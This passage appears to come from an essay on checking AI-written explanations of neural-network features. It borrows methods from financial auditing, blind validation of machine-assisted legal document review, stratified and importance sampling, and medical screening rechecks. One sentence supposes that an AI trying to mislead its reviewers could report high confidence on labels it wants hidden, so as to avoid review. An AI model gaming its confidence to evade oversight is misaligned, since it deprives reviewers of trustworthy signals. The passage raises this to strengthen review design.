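Both experiments are about fifty years old and involved individuals with small debts or savings, so companies with their own accounting staff may reply more carefully. But other studies from the period, which Yeary summarises, found similar problems. In one, 91% of bank customers answered a pre-filled request, but only 59% reported that its code number was wrong. In another, 54% of borrowers did not answer a first request on a blank form, compared with 28% for a pre-filled one. Eugene Sauls, who ran that experiment,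 still proposed using blank forms and sending more of them.

### Which explanations merit a sealed hypothesis

The standards only partly support the idea that auditors work out their own figure where judgment is widest and the company has most reason to get it wrong. Estimates depend on subjective assumptions, and the PCAOB tells auditors to watch for management bias in them, but it still lets auditors test an estimate by examining the company's own process. Blank forms are useful for customer balances, which involve hardly any judgment, and analytical procedures need an independent expectation even when the risk is low.

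The evidence suggests that an independent figure is most valuable when the auditor doubts the process behind the company's figure and has separate information from which to produce another.

For AI explanations, the first candidates for a sealed hypothesis are therefore labels from a process with a known gap, such as one that used only the strongest activations. The reviewer would need fresh excerpts from the whole range of activations rather than the AI's selection.

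The PCAOB's guidance on assumptions suggests further candidates for independent-first review. Under this guidance, an assumption is significant if a small change in it would greatly alter the estimate, if it is open to manipulation or bias, or if it rests on data that can't be observed directly. The first test would apply to labels whose meaning changes when the team rewords the prompt, as happened with the neuron that GPT-4 linked first to achievement and then to evaluation. The second would apply to pipelines that generate many explanations and keep only the one that scores best, whether or not it is right.

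Reviewers have less reason to check labels that software can test directly. If a feature is labelled as responding only to the word "Wednesday", a program can search millions of words of text for exceptions. Choosing which labels to review could save a team many follow-ups. If label reviewers behaved like the store's customers, finding each extra error would take about 4.5 extra follow-ups in a group where 20% of labels were wrong, and about 88 in a group where 1% were.

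## Court-ordered blind checks of machine-assisted document review

Auditors who work out their own figure can usually also see the company's. Some American courts have approved a stricter check, in which a lawyer judges a random sample of documents without knowing how software or earlier reviewers classified them.

Each side in a civil lawsuit can ask the other for relevant documents, and a large company may have to search millions of emails and files to find them. In technology-assisted review (TAR), software learns from lawyers' decisions about some of the documents and ranks the rest by how likely they are to be relevant. People read the highest-ranked documents and leave most of the others unread. The other side has to trust that the unread documents contain little of importance, much as users of a large batch of AI-written labels have to trust the ones that nobody reviewed.

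### The Broiler Chicken order

In 2016 a food distributor sued more than a dozen large US poultry producers, alleging that they had manipulated the supply of chicken to keep prices high. ACEDS's *TAR Protocol Rules the Roost* recounts that the case came to involve nearly 30 defendants, and that the court appointed Maura Grossman, a leading researcher on TAR, as special master to resolve disputes over electronic documents. Magistrate Judge Gilbert (2018), in *Order Regarding Search Methodology for Electronically Stored Information*, required each party to check its finished review in five steps:

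1. The party divides its documents into those that reviewers coded relevant, those that reviewers coded irrelevant, and those that the software left unread.
2. It draws 500 documents at random from the relevant group, 500 from the irrelevant group and 2,000 from the unread group.
3. It mixes all 3,000 together, with "no indication of the Subcollection from which the documents were derived" and no sign of their earlier coding.
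4. A subject-matter expert, meaning a lawyer who knows the case, codes every document as relevant or irrelevant.
5. The party gives the other side a table of the expert's decisions, a copy of any relevant document in the sample that it had not already handed over (apart from legally privileged ones), and an estimate of recall, the share of all relevant documents that the review found.

The blinding depends on the mixing, because an expert who received only the 2,000 unread documents would know that the software had ranked them all low, and might skim them. A party that reviewed everything by hand has to pass the same test, with 2,500 documents from those it marked irrelevant.

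### Recall from three groups

Suppose a company has a million documents, and the expert's coding gives these results:

| Group | Documents | Sample | Relevant in the sample | Estimated relevant in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coded relevant | 50,000 | 500 | 450 (90%) | 45,000 |
| Coded irrelevant | 50,000 | 500 | 20 (4%) | 2,000 |
| Unread | 900,000 | 2,000 | 20 (1%) | 9,000 |

The review found 45,000 of an estimated 56,000 relevant documents:

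recall = 45,000 / (45,000 + 2,000 + 9,000) ≈ 80%

If the expert had found 30 relevant documents among the 2,000 unread ones instead of 20, the rate would be 1.5%, the estimate for the unread group would rise to 13,500, and recall would fall to about 74%. Finding ten more relevant documents in the sample of documents coded irrelevant would lower recall only to about 79%, because each document in that sample represents 100 documents, compared with 450 for each one in the unread sample.

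The unread group therefore needs the largest sample, even though almost everything in it is irrelevant. The table shows how the size of that sample affects the uncertainty, assuming 1% of the sampled documents are relevant in each case. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals and ignore the smaller uncertainty from the other two groups.

| Unread documents sampled | Relevant documents found | Plausible range for recall |
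|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 66% to 90% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 71% to 88% |
| 2,000 | 20 | 74% to 86% |

A team that has searched a batch of AI-written labels for errors can do the same calculation. Suppose it has rejected 400 of 10,000 labels, AI-first reviewers have approved 600, and nobody has read the other 9,000. A blind check finds that 90% of the rejected labels, 4% of the approved labels and 5% of the unread labels are wrong. The team has caught 360 of 834 wrong labels, or 43%, even though 95% of the unread labels are right.

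Gilbert treats recall of about 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, but does not make it a pass mark. The two sides must also consider the content of the missed documents. A lower figure may be acceptable if these are mostly duplicates or marginal, but a review with higher recall may still have missed something important. If the documents left unread or marked irrelevant still include a substantial number that are new and significant, the party continues the review and repeats the check.

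### Later versions of the protocol

Parties in other cases have reused the blinding clause almost word for word but changed the sample. One example is the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Validation Protocol Order* (2020), used in a peanut farmers' antitrust case. In *[Proposed] Stipulated Order Regarding Use of Technology Assisted Review* (2025), both sides in a lawsuit against the health insurer Cigna adopted a protocol from a related case.

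| Case | Documents in the blind sample | Standard for recall |
|---|---|---|
| Broiler Chicken | 500 coded relevant, 500 coded irrelevant, 2,000 unread | About 70% to 80%, as a guide |
| Peanut Farmers | 300 coded relevant, up to 2,500 others | The same guide, with a target margin of error of 3 percentage points |
| Cigna | 250 coded relevant, 250 coded irrelevant, 250 irrelevant but attached to relevant documents, 1,000 unread | 75% counts as reasonable unless the other side shows otherwise |

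The peanut order's 3-point margin is hard to achieve when relevant documents are rare. In the invented collection, a sample of 2,500 from the 950,000 documents outside the relevant group would give a margin of about 6 points. Reaching 3 points would take more than 9,000 documents, so the cap of 2,500 would apply.

The peanut order is also hard to carry out. It tells the party to mix the two samples so that the expert cannot tell them apart, but the party must finish reviewing the 300 documents coded relevant before it can set the size of the other sample. If the same expert codes those 300 first, the expert can infer that every later document comes from the other sample. Fixing both sizes in advance, as in the other two cases, avoids this.

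The Cigna protocol sets a firmer recall threshold but samples fewer unread documents. With 1,000 unread documents in the sample, a recall estimate just above 75% could easily come from a review whose true recall is below 70%. The parties must report an exact confidence interval for the unread group, so the other side can see how uncertain the estimate is. They also agreed that Cigna could use one validation sample in both lawsuits, which saves the expert from coding a second one.

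### What the blind check costs

Software can easily shuffle documents and hide their codes, but an expert still has to read each document without help, which takes much longer. At an assumed one minute per document, the Broiler Chicken sample would take an expert 50 hours to read.

A 50-hour check adds proportionally far more work to an AI review than to a traditional one. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* discusses a 2026 study in which the law firm Redgrave ran two reviews of the same 45,004 documents from a public archive on opioids. A team of 24 people using TAR software spent 1,123 hours, while a review by a language model took 18 hours of one lawyer's time. A 50-hour check would add less than 5% to the team's hours but would take nearly three times as long as the lawyer's work.

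### Errors that blinding leaves in place

If the expert overlooks a fifth of the relevant documents in every group, all three estimates fall by a fifth and recall stays at 80%. The recall estimate becomes inaccurate when the expert is less careful with one group than with the others, which blinding guards against. For example, an expert who knew which documents the software had left unread, and overlooked half of the relevant ones among them, would report recall of 87%.

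A blind check does much less about differences of opinion. The gap between 80% and 74% in the example comes from ten documents out of 2,000, and two careful lawyers could easily disagree about that many. Cormack and Grossman (2017) cite the researcher Ellen Voorhees's finding that people agree with one another at about 65% recall and 65% precision. If one person's decisions served as the answer key for another's, the second person would find about 65% of the relevant documents, and about 65% of the documents they marked relevant would be correct. Cormack and Grossman report that TAR systems can score considerably higher, so a single expert's opinion may be too rough a standard for measuring the best of them.

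Reviewers can also be far less thorough than they believe. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, cite a 1985 experiment in which experienced lawyers thought their keyword searches had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but the searches had found only about 20%. They also cite a 2011 study in which human reviewers missed between 20% and 75% of the relevant documents.

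Another difficulty is that the producing party, the side handing over documents, chooses the expert. The Broiler Chicken order allows it to choose a lawyer who worked on the original review. Such a lawyer may remember some of the documents and probably shares the party's view of what counts as relevant. A narrow view can raise the recall estimate even in a blind check. The relevant documents that the software ranked low are likely to be borderline, so a strict expert will reject a larger share of them than of the clear cases the review found.

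The other side has little chance to notice this, because it receives copies of the missed documents the expert called relevant but not of those the expert called irrelevant. Some courts have let the other side see more. In July 2026, in a case brought by the Federal Trade Commission, a court ordered Uber to hand over a random sample of the training documents its reviewers had tagged as irrelevant, according to *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026).

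Many validation checks in litigation are not independent. In *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery*, Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024) note that the same decisions often train the software, determine when the review stops and then validate it. They instead built blind assessments into the review and demonstrated the approach in litigation over the collapse of a large insurer.

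### Documents outside the sample

The Redgrave study shows that a check can overstate how much relevant material was found when it leaves out one of the three groups. The human team used the standard check, sampling the documents it had set aside, and estimated that it had found 100% of the relevant material. A random sample of the whole collection gave an estimate of 64%. Cameron explains that when a reviewer wrongly codes a relevant document as irrelevant, the document is left out of the production and the software is trained on the error, and that the standard check cannot detect either problem.

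The Broiler Chicken sample includes 500 documents coded irrelevant to catch such mistakes. If reviewers in the invented collection had wrongly rejected 10,000 relevant documents instead of 2,000, true recall would be 70%. Checking only the documents coded relevant and the unread documents would give 83% in both cases. A team auditing AI-written labels would make the same error if it sampled only the labels nobody had read and assumed AI-first reviewers were right about the rest.

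Even the full protocol covers only documents that entered the review. Companies often use keywords to shrink a collection first, and the Broiler Chicken order assumes the parties have already established that the remaining collection is complete enough. If keywords had removed another million documents from the example, and 1% of those were relevant, recall over all the documents would be about 68%. A neuron-labeling pipeline has a similar gap if it leaves features unlabeled because it found no text that activated them.

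### Reviews by language models

Lawyers now use language models to decide which documents are relevant. In aiR for Review, a widely used tool from the software company Relativity, a lawyer writes a prompt describing what counts as relevant, and the tool gives a prediction, a score and a written rationale for each document. According to Berman and colleagues, it also writes an argument against its own prediction. These rationales are AI-generated explanations, and a validator who reads one before coding a document is doing AI-first review.

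According to Relativity's *Setting up aiR for Review prompt criteria validation*, updated in February 2026, validators see the AI's predictions by default while they code the sample, unless someone turns the display off. Relativity warns that the display may bias them towards agreeing with the AI. The AI's written justifications are available in the same viewer.

By contrast, Ahmadia and colleagues recommend that validators code the sample without seeing how the AI or anyone else classified it, although three of the five authors work at Relativity. They also caution that a rationale may not reflect how the model reached its answer and may make reviewers rely on it too much. ILTA, a legal technology association, is less firm in its guide to generative AI for English litigation, suggesting that parties consider validating without consulting AI-written summaries.

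Courts have said little about this. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, decided in June 2026, LinkedIn used aiR to make the final decisions on relevance, and people checked samples. The plaintiffs asked for error estimates and the number of human reviewers. Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the judge refused, partly because the plaintiffs had not identified a specific deficiency in what LinkedIn had produced. The ruling treated the language model as another form of technology-assisted review (TAR) but did not adopt the safeguards from the separate Broiler Chicken order. A party in LinkedIn's position could therefore run an unblinded check without the other side finding out.

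The parties in *James v. Cerebras*, a copyright case, agreed to disclose much more. Their July 2026 protocol, described in eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026), requires each side to reveal its prompts and to sample the documents that the AI excluded, at 95% confidence with a margin of error of 2 percentage points. This takes about 2,400 documents, on the usual cautious assumption that half of the excluded documents could be relevant. Twigger's *The First Stipulated ESI Protocol For Generative AI Review* details the protocol's requirements, including human confirmation of privilege decisions and checks for invented content, but mentions no rule that hides the AI's answer from validators. Validators who receive only excluded documents would know the answer anyway, because the AI rejected every document in the sample.

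The Cerebras protocol also sets an expected maximum of 3% for elusion, the share of excluded documents that are relevant. Twigger considers this demanding. It would be lenient in the invented collection, because 3% of the 900,000 unread documents is 27,000 missed relevant documents, which would bring recall down to 61%. Ahmadia and colleagues warn against reading 3% elusion as 97% recall. The Cerebras parties must also report recall, so a low figure would still be disclosed.

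A 2024 article in the journal of the Sedona Conference, a legal research institute, addresses a different risk, which is that the person who writes the prompt might fit it to the test. The article, which Ahmadia and colleagues quote, advises that this person should not review the control documents or learn what they contain. The reviewers could still see the AI's answers under this rule.

### Changing an answer after reading the AI's reasons

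Ahmadia and colleagues recommend a second pass, in which validators see the original classifications that conflict with their own and may change their decisions. A log records every change, since without it the party could report only the revised decisions. If the expert in the invented collection read the AI's reasons and withdrew half of the 20 relevant findings among the unread documents, reported recall would rise from 80% to 87%.

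The Redgrave study tested how readily an expert would change his relevance decisions after seeing an AI's reasoning. He first coded 1,000 documents without seeing the AI's output and marked 73 as relevant. The researchers then showed him the AI's reasoning on 151 documents he had marked irrelevant. He changed 10 to relevant and 6 more to borderline.

The researchers concluded that the AI had caught documents the expert had missed. Cameron objects that the AI may just have persuaded the expert, since no second expert judged who was right. The researchers also never tested whether the AI could persuade the first expert to reverse any of his 73 decisions that a document was relevant. To distinguish correction from persuasion, a second expert would have to judge the disputed documents blind, and the AI would have to challenge both the relevant and the not-relevant decisions.

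Cameron also points out that recall and precision measure only whether the AI's yes-or-no answers were right. A model can mark the right document for the wrong reason, and this still counts as a success in a blind check of relevance. To check the rationales, the expert could write a one-line reason for each document coded relevant before seeing the AI's reason. The Broiler Chicken sample in the example contains 490 such documents. At a minute each, writing the reasons would add about 8 hours to the 50 hours, not including the time to compare them with the AI's.

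## Choosing which explanations to check by risk

In the example based on the Broiler Chicken order, a document that reviewers had coded relevant was 4.5 times as likely to enter the blind sample as an unread one, and the recall calculation corrected for the difference. A team checking AI-written explanations can also use unequal chances of selection to focus its reviews where they are most useful. Oikarinen did this to cut the cost of evaluating explanations of neurons in image-recognition networks.

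### Importance sampling within one explanation

An explanation of one of these neurons names a concept, such as "dog". Oikarinen scores it by the correlation between the neuron's activation on each image and whether the image shows the concept. Software can record the activations, but people have to label which images show the concept. Labeling 50,000 images costs about $600 per explanation.

A random sample of images is cheaper but often useless, because many concepts are rare. If 50 of the 50,000 images show the concept, a random sample of 180 has an 84% chance of including none of them. Oikarinen instead uses importance sampling, which shows people the informative images more often and then corrects for having done so:

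1. A cheap image model called SigLIP estimates whether each image shows the concept.
2. Software gives each image a chance of selection in proportion to how much it is likely to contribute to the correlation, judging from SigLIP's estimate and the neuron's activation.
3. The software blends these chances with equal chances for all images, giving the equal chances 20% of the total.
4. People say which of the selected images show the concept.
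5. The software multiplies each answer by p/q, where q is the image's actual chance of selection and p is the chance it would have had in a simple random sample.

An image with ten times the usual chance of selection therefore counts one tenth as much. The equal chances in step 3 keep q at or above a fifth of p, so no answer counts more than five times as much as it would in a simple random sample. Monetary unit sampling also corrects for unequal chances, but it bases them on recorded amounts instead of a model's predictions.

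In a paper published at the CVPR computer vision conference in 2026, Oikarinen reports that importance sampling reduced the number of images needed by a factor of about 13, and a better way of combining people's answers reduced the number of ratings per image by a factor of about 3. Together, the two methods cut the cost of a study of 1,000 explanations about 40-fold, from about $90,000 to $2,160. An earlier poster version by Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, gave a saving of about 60-fold, from $45,000 to $800.

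### Combining unreliable ratings

The raters were crowd workers who gave the wrong answer about 23% of the time. The usual remedy is to ask several people and take a majority vote, but this works badly for rare concepts. Suppose that 5% of images show the concept and that two of three raters say a particular image does. Bayes' rule compares the two ways this could happen:

- The image shows the concept, and one rater missed it: 0.05 × 0.77² × 0.23 ≈ 0.007
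- The image does not show it, and two raters were wrong: 0.95 × 0.23² × 0.77 ≈ 0.039

If two of the three raters say yes, the chance that the image shows the concept is 0.007 / (0.007 + 0.039), or about 15%, although a majority vote would count it as a yes. Even if all three say yes, the chance is only about 66%. Oikarinen uses these probabilities in place of votes, and can replace the starting figure of 5% with SigLIP's estimate for that image. If that estimate is 50%, two yes answers out of three raise the chance to 77%.

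This makes the result partly the model's opinion, which stops helping once there are enough human ratings. In Oikarinen's tests, SigLIP alone was about as accurate as SigLIP combined with 100 human ratings per explanation. The combination was best between 100 and 1,000 ratings. Above 1,000, leaving SigLIP's estimates out of the combining step worked better.

The method costs $2.16 per explanation, compared with about $7.50 for independent-first review at 7.5 minutes and $60 an hour, but its raters did a much simpler job. They saw a concept and 15 images and selected the images that showed the concept, which took about 15 seconds. They wrote no hypotheses, so the study does not show what independent-first review would cost. They also didn't have to decide whether the explanation was right, which left less room for automation bias.

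Oikarinen's sampling is also only for choosing which images to show for one explanation. The study picked the neurons themselves at random, 100 from each of two networks. A team with 10,000 explanations first has to choose which ones to review.

### Flagged and unflagged explanations

Suppose a cheap automatic check flags 1,000 of the 10,000 explanations as risky. If 20% of the flagged explanations and 1% of the other 9,000 are wrong, the batch contains 200 + 90 = 290 errors, or 2.9%. The team can review 300 explanations, and for simplicity we assume its reviewers always recognise an error.

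The team can treat the two groups as strata, meaning that it draws a separate random sample from each. It then estimates the error rate of the whole batch by weighting each sample by the size of its group:

estimated error rate = W₁e₁ + W₂e₂

W₁ and W₂ are the groups' shares of the batch (0.1 and 0.9), and e₁ and e₂ are the shares of wrong explanations in the two samples. The standard error measures how far such an estimate typically falls from the truth. If p₁ and p₂ are the true error rates and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of reviews,

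standard error = √(W₁²p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + W₂²p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

This ignores a small correction for sampling without replacement. The split that makes the standard error smallest is called Neyman allocation, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman. It gives each group reviews in proportion to its size multiplied by its variability:

n₁ = n × W₁S₁ / (W₁S₁ + W₂S₂), where S = √(p(1 − p))

Here W₁S₁ is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 and W₂S₂ is 0.9 × 0.0995 ≈ 0.09, so about 93 reviews go to the flagged group and 207 to the unflagged group. A flagged explanation is 20 times as likely to be wrong but only about four times as likely to get a review. The unflagged group is so large that a small mistake in estimating its error rate has a big effect on the estimate for the batch.

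| Plan for 300 reviews | Flagged | Unflagged | Errors found | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | About 30 | About 270 | 9 | 0.97 |
| In proportion to group size | 30 | 270 | 9 | 0.91 |
| Neyman allocation | 93 | 207 | 21 | 0.75 |
| Equal split | 150 | 150 | 32 | 0.80 |
| Flagged only | 300 | 0 | 60 | No estimate for the batch |

A simple random sample would need about 500 reviews to match the precision of Neyman allocation. The flag therefore saves about 200 reviews, or 25 hours at 7.5 minutes each.

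### Finding errors or estimating their rate

Reviewing only flagged explanations finds the most errors but provides the least information about the whole batch. The team learns that about 20% of the flagged explanations are wrong, which is about 200 errors. The unflagged group could contain any number of errors, so the error rate of the whole batch could be anywhere from 2% to 92%.

A team that only wants to correct errors may not mind this. It finds one error per 5 reviews (about 38 minutes) in the flagged group, compared with one per 100 reviews (12.5 hours) in the unflagged group. But correcting the 60 errors found in 300 flagged reviews lowers the overall error rate only from 2.9% to 2.3%. Reviewing all 1,000 flagged explanations takes about 125 hours and still leaves the 90 errors in the unflagged group.

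Many teams will want both a good estimate and a long list of errors, and the equal split is a reasonable compromise. It finds about 50% more errors than Neyman allocation and raises the standard error only from 0.75 to 0.80 points.

Whichever plan the team uses, it has to weight each review by the number of explanations it represents. Under Neyman allocation, the reviewers find about 19 errors in the flagged sample and 2 in the unflagged one. Each flagged review represents about 10.8 explanations and each unflagged review about 43.5, so the estimate is 19 × 10.8 + 2 × 43.5 ≈ 290 errors, or 2.9%. Without the weights, the team would divide 21 errors by 300 reviews and get 7%. With a tolerable error rate of 5%, it might then reject a batch that was well within the limit.

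The standard error is a rough guide when a sample contains so few errors. There is about a 12% chance that the 207 reviews of unflagged explanations will find no errors, and the usual formula would then give a standard error of zero for that group. The 3/n rule gives a more realistic upper limit of 1.4%, or about 130 wrong explanations. If the reviews find two errors, the auditors' factor of 6.30 gives an upper limit of about 3%.

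### When some reviews take longer

Flagged explanations may take longer to review, for instance because they lead to more disagreements. An extra review in a group reduces the squared standard error by roughly W²S²/n². The best plan makes this reduction the same per minute of work in both groups, so that moving time from one to the other would not help. If c₁ and c₂ are the minutes per review and B is the total time, this gives

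n₁ = B × (W₁S₁/√c₁) / (W₁S₁√c₁ + W₂S₂√c₂)

Suppose that a flagged explanation takes 30 minutes, an unflagged one takes 7.5, and the team has 37.5 hours.

| Plan | Flagged | Unflagged | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | About 23 | About 208 | 1.10 |
| Neyman allocation, ignoring the difference in time | 48 | 108 | 1.04 |
| Allocation by time | 35 | 160 | 0.98 |

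Because the formula uses the square root of the time, the flagged group's share relative to the other's would only halve if flagged reviews took four times as long. Smaller differences hardly matter. If flagged reviews took a third longer, the adjusted plan would be almost exactly as precise as ordinary Neyman allocation.

### Using an AI's confidence to form the groups

Neyman allocation depends on error rates that the team does not know before it starts. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, tested how much this matters using 8,000 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. They had AI models state their confidence in each answer, grouped the answers by confidence, and drew random samples from each group. They repeated this simulated audit 5,000 times. Since the correct answers were known, they could compare each estimate with the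 truth.

The table shows the typical error in estimating the accuracy of the model GPT-5.5, which was 80.54%, from 200 checked answers.

| How the 200 checks were divided | Typical error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Equally between confidence groups | 4.56 |
| In proportion to group size | 2.46 |
| Neyman allocation with the true error rates | 2.41 |

A simple random sample of 200 would have a typical error of about 2.8 points, so grouping by confidence helped only a little. Even with perfect knowledge, Neyman allocation gave the same benefit as about 30% more checks. The equal split was much worse than no grouping, because most of the answers fell into a few confidence groups and many of the checks went to the small ones. The equal split works well in the example of 10,000 explanations only because the small flagged group has a very high error rate. A team that knows little about its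 groups should therefore start with proportional allocation.

None of these estimates relied on the AI's confidence being accurate. On a second benchmark with images, all eight models were overconfident on average, one of them by almost 60 percentage points. Confidence is used only to sort answers into groups, and the estimates come from checking a random sample of each group. If an AI is 90% confident in answers that are right half the time, the checks on that group will reveal this.

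Choi, Kuai and colleagues also describe a way to approximate Neyman allocation with a pilot. The team reviews 10 items from each group, estimates each group's variability, and divides the remaining reviews accordingly. They add half an error and half a correct answer to each group's pilot counts, because a group with no errors in 10 reviews would otherwise appear to have no variability.

In the example, a pilot would typically find 2 errors in the flagged group and none in the other. The team would then assign about 51 of the remaining 280 reviews to the flagged group and about 229 to the unflagged group. Because the pilot results influenced this split, the team cannot pool them with the later results. It has to count the pilot results directly and use only the later reviews to estimate the rest of each group. The standard error is then about 0.81 points, which is higher than the ideal 0.75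 but still lower than with simple random sampling.

A second AI model could also judge every answer, with human labels used only to measure the judge's mistakes. This reduced human labeling for only 6 of the 56 model pairs tested on MMLU-Pro, and for none on the image benchmark. Judges were often correct because most answers were right, but they accepted too many of the wrong ones.

### Errors that are easy to fix

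A risk score ranks explanations by how likely they are to be wrong, but finding an error helps users only if someone can correct it. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, compared a ranking by risk with one that also considers the benefits and costs of a review:

review value = risk × ease of repair × impact / cost of review

They tested both on 720 answers based on financial tables and scientific claims. The researchers had planted errors in half of the answers, and the budget allowed 144 reviews.

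| | Ranked by risk | Ranked by review value |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers left unreviewed | 60.5% | 60.0% |
| Wrong answers still wrong after possible repairs | 88.1% | 71.6% |
| Repairs made, approximately | 43 | 102 |

Both rankings found close to the most errors that 144 reviews could catch, which is 40% of the 360 wrong answers. The ranking by review value led to more than twice as many repairs as the other because it placed errors with an obvious correction higher, such as a wrong number whose correct value is in the source table.

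The gain depended on the researchers' own ratings of how easy each type of error is to repair, and no human reviewers took part. When the researchers raised the two components of those ratings by 0.2, the gain disappeared. The errors left unreviewed also tended to be more serious. Weighted by impact, they accounted for 67% of the harm from wrong answers, compared with 55% under the ranking by risk.

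In one detailed run, the ranking by review value selected about 93% of the wrong numbers but none of the 60 answers that overstated the scope of a finding. The second result is more worrying for neuron labels, which can also be too broad. For example, a feature might be labelled "the word 'stop'" when it is active only after "don't" or "won't". Such labels take work to repair because the reviewer has to work out how narrow the label should be. A team that favoured easy repairs could report many corrections while leaving nearly all of the overly broad labels in the batch.

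### Cases that the standard does not settle

The team can also flag explanations for which its own standard gives no clear answer. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studied comparisons of two AI responses using several criteria. If one response is at least as good on every criterion and better on one, it wins. If each is better on some criterion, the winner depends on how much each criterion matters, which many grading rubrics do not specify.

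Allowing some explicit trade-offs between criteria let the researchers decide an additional 2.5% of the comparisons in HUMAINE, a set of human ratings. These decisions conflicted with the rater's overall preference 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% for comparisons that needed no trade-off. The researchers use the comparisons that remain undecided to set priorities for human review.

The criteria for judging labels can also conflict. One label may cover nearly all the texts that activate a feature but also many that don't, while another is precise but misses some of the activating texts. A team could flag labels that score well on coverage and badly on precision, or the reverse. It would be sensible to calculate this flag from the scores instead of asking an AI judge which cases are unclear. Pan and colleagues gave GPT-6.1-sol a set of 400 comparisons with conflicting criteria and no rule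 for trading them off. The model failed to state the assumption behind its verdict in 29.8% of the comparisons.

This sort of flag identifies disputes about the standard more than mistakes by the AI. Reviewers may spend a long time on the flagged labels without reaching agreement, so a team with many flagged labels should probably clarify its standard before paying for more reviews.

### When the risk score is wrong

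The next table applies the same Neyman plan, with 93 flagged and 207 unflagged reviews, to batches that each contain 290 errors and differ only in the quality of the flag.

| Quality of the flag | Flagged that are wrong | Unflagged that are wrong | Errors found under the Neyman plan | Standard error (percentage points) | Errors found if all 300 reviews are flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As good as expected | 20% | 1% | 21 | 0.75 | 60 |
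| No better than chance | 2.9% | 2.9% | 9 | 1.06 | 9 |
| Misses every error | 0% | 3.2% | 7 | 1.10 | 0 |

A bad flag makes the Neyman plan slightly less precise than a simple random sample, which has a standard error of 0.97 points. The estimate still centres on the true rate of 2.9%, because every explanation had a known chance of selection. If the team reviewed only flagged explanations and the flag missed every error, it would find no errors in 300 reviews. The team might conclude that its riskiest explanations were sound and the rest must be better.

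Oikarinen's results for images also suggest that a poor guide does little harm if the sampling corrects for it. For concepts that SigLIP could hardly recognise, guided sampling had an average relative error of 26.8%, almost the same as the 27.1% for random sampling. For concepts that it recognised almost perfectly, the error was 8.9% with guided sampling and 67.7% with random sampling. The neuron's activation also guided the selection, which is probably partly why a poor estimate from SigLIP did not increase the error.

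The case in the table's third row is most likely when the score comes from the system under review. An AI that misunderstands a feature may be just as confident in its wrong label as in its right ones. On MMLU-Pro, more confident answers were generally more accurate, but in Park and colleagues' test, ranking answers by self-confidence left 79.3% of wrong answers unreviewed, compared with 80.0% for a random order. Those errors were planted, so confidence might be more useful for finding a model's own mistakes, but a team shouldn't assume this without checking.

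A separate scoring model is safer only if it doesn't share the first model's limitations, such as being shown only the strongest activations. An AI system that was trying to mislead its reviewers, and had learned that low confidence triggers a review, could also report high confidence in the labels it was trying to hide.

Computer security has a similar problem with confident mistakes. Intrusion detectors can label a new type of attack as harmless with high confidence, so a team that reviews only uncertain cases never sees it. *PAIRAUDIT* (Tao and Jiang, 2026) scores each case by whether its prediction forms an unusual pattern with those of connected cases. To test whether this score is better, Tao and Jiang pair cases that it would add to the review queue with cases that it would remove, and reviewers check both members of randomly chosen pairs. If the additions contain clearly more errors,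 the team adopts the rest of the proposed changes.

The comparison used about 5% of the review budget on average. Even with those reviews counted, the method corrected more errors on average than uncertainty-based review in all four main tasks. A team with 300 reviews could use about 15 of them to compare two risk scores for explanations. This would show which score finds more errors, but not how many errors both miss.

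### How large the random share should be

To estimate what its risk score misses, the team has to give every explanation some chance of selection, because weighting can't correct for a group that has none. A very small chance is also a problem when the team sets a different chance for each explanation instead of using two groups. If an explanation with one hundredth of the average chance is selected and turns out to be wrong, it counts as 100 errors and adds 33 percentage points to an estimate based on 300 reviews. If a fifth of the selections are purely random, as in Oikarinen's method, each error counts as at most five and adds at most about 1.7 points.

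Choosing a fifth of the reviews at random is enough to limit the weights, but it may be too few to detect a failing risk score. A fifth of 300 reviews is 60, and about 54 of those will be of unflagged explanations. Even if all 54 explanations are correct, up to 5.6% of the unflagged group, or about 500 explanations, could still be wrong. The size of the random share should therefore depend on the error rate the team needs to rule out in that group. Ruling out 2% takes 150 reviews that find no errors, and ruling out 1% takes 300, which is the whole budget.

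These limits hold only if reviewers are equally careful with both groups, so the team should mix the groups and hide the flags, as the Broiler Chicken order requires for documents. The team should also draw the random share after the AI has written its explanations and confidence scores, so that neither can depend on which explanations a person will check.

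## Medical screening by fixed fraction and by risk tier

A federal regulation sets the minimum size of the random share for US laboratories that screen for cervical cancer. In a smear test, a trained reader called a cytotechnologist searches a slide of cervical cells for cancer or precancerous changes. Most slides are negative, and a missed abnormality may go unnoticed for years. Breast screening programmes have a similar problem, and a large Swedish trial used an AI risk score to decide which mammograms got a second reader.

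### The 10% rule

US federal regulations (eCFR, title 42, section 493.1274) require a laboratory to recheck at least 10% of the cases that its cytotechnologists read as negative. The laboratory selects these cases at random from its whole caseload but must include some from patients with an above-average risk of cervical cancer. A supervisor or an experienced cytotechnologist must finish the recheck before the laboratory can report the result.

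A senior specialist confirms every slide that a cytotechnologist reads as abnormal. If a patient turns out to have cancer or a high-grade lesion (a serious precancerous change), the laboratory rechecks her negative slides from the previous five years.

No reader may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours, and that number must be spread over at least 8 hours of work, an average of 4.8 minutes per slide. This is an absolute maximum under the regulation, and laboratories may not use it as a target. Each reader also has a personal limit, which is based partly on the results of the 10% recheck and reassessed at least every six months. New York State's public health laboratory, the Wadsworth Center (2026), has proposed a lower limit of 80 cervical slides a day, or 6 minutes each.

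The 10% recheck serves both to catch missed abnormalities and to measure how often each reader misses them. It can't catch many, because up to nine tenths of the negative slides get no second look.

### A minute for every slide

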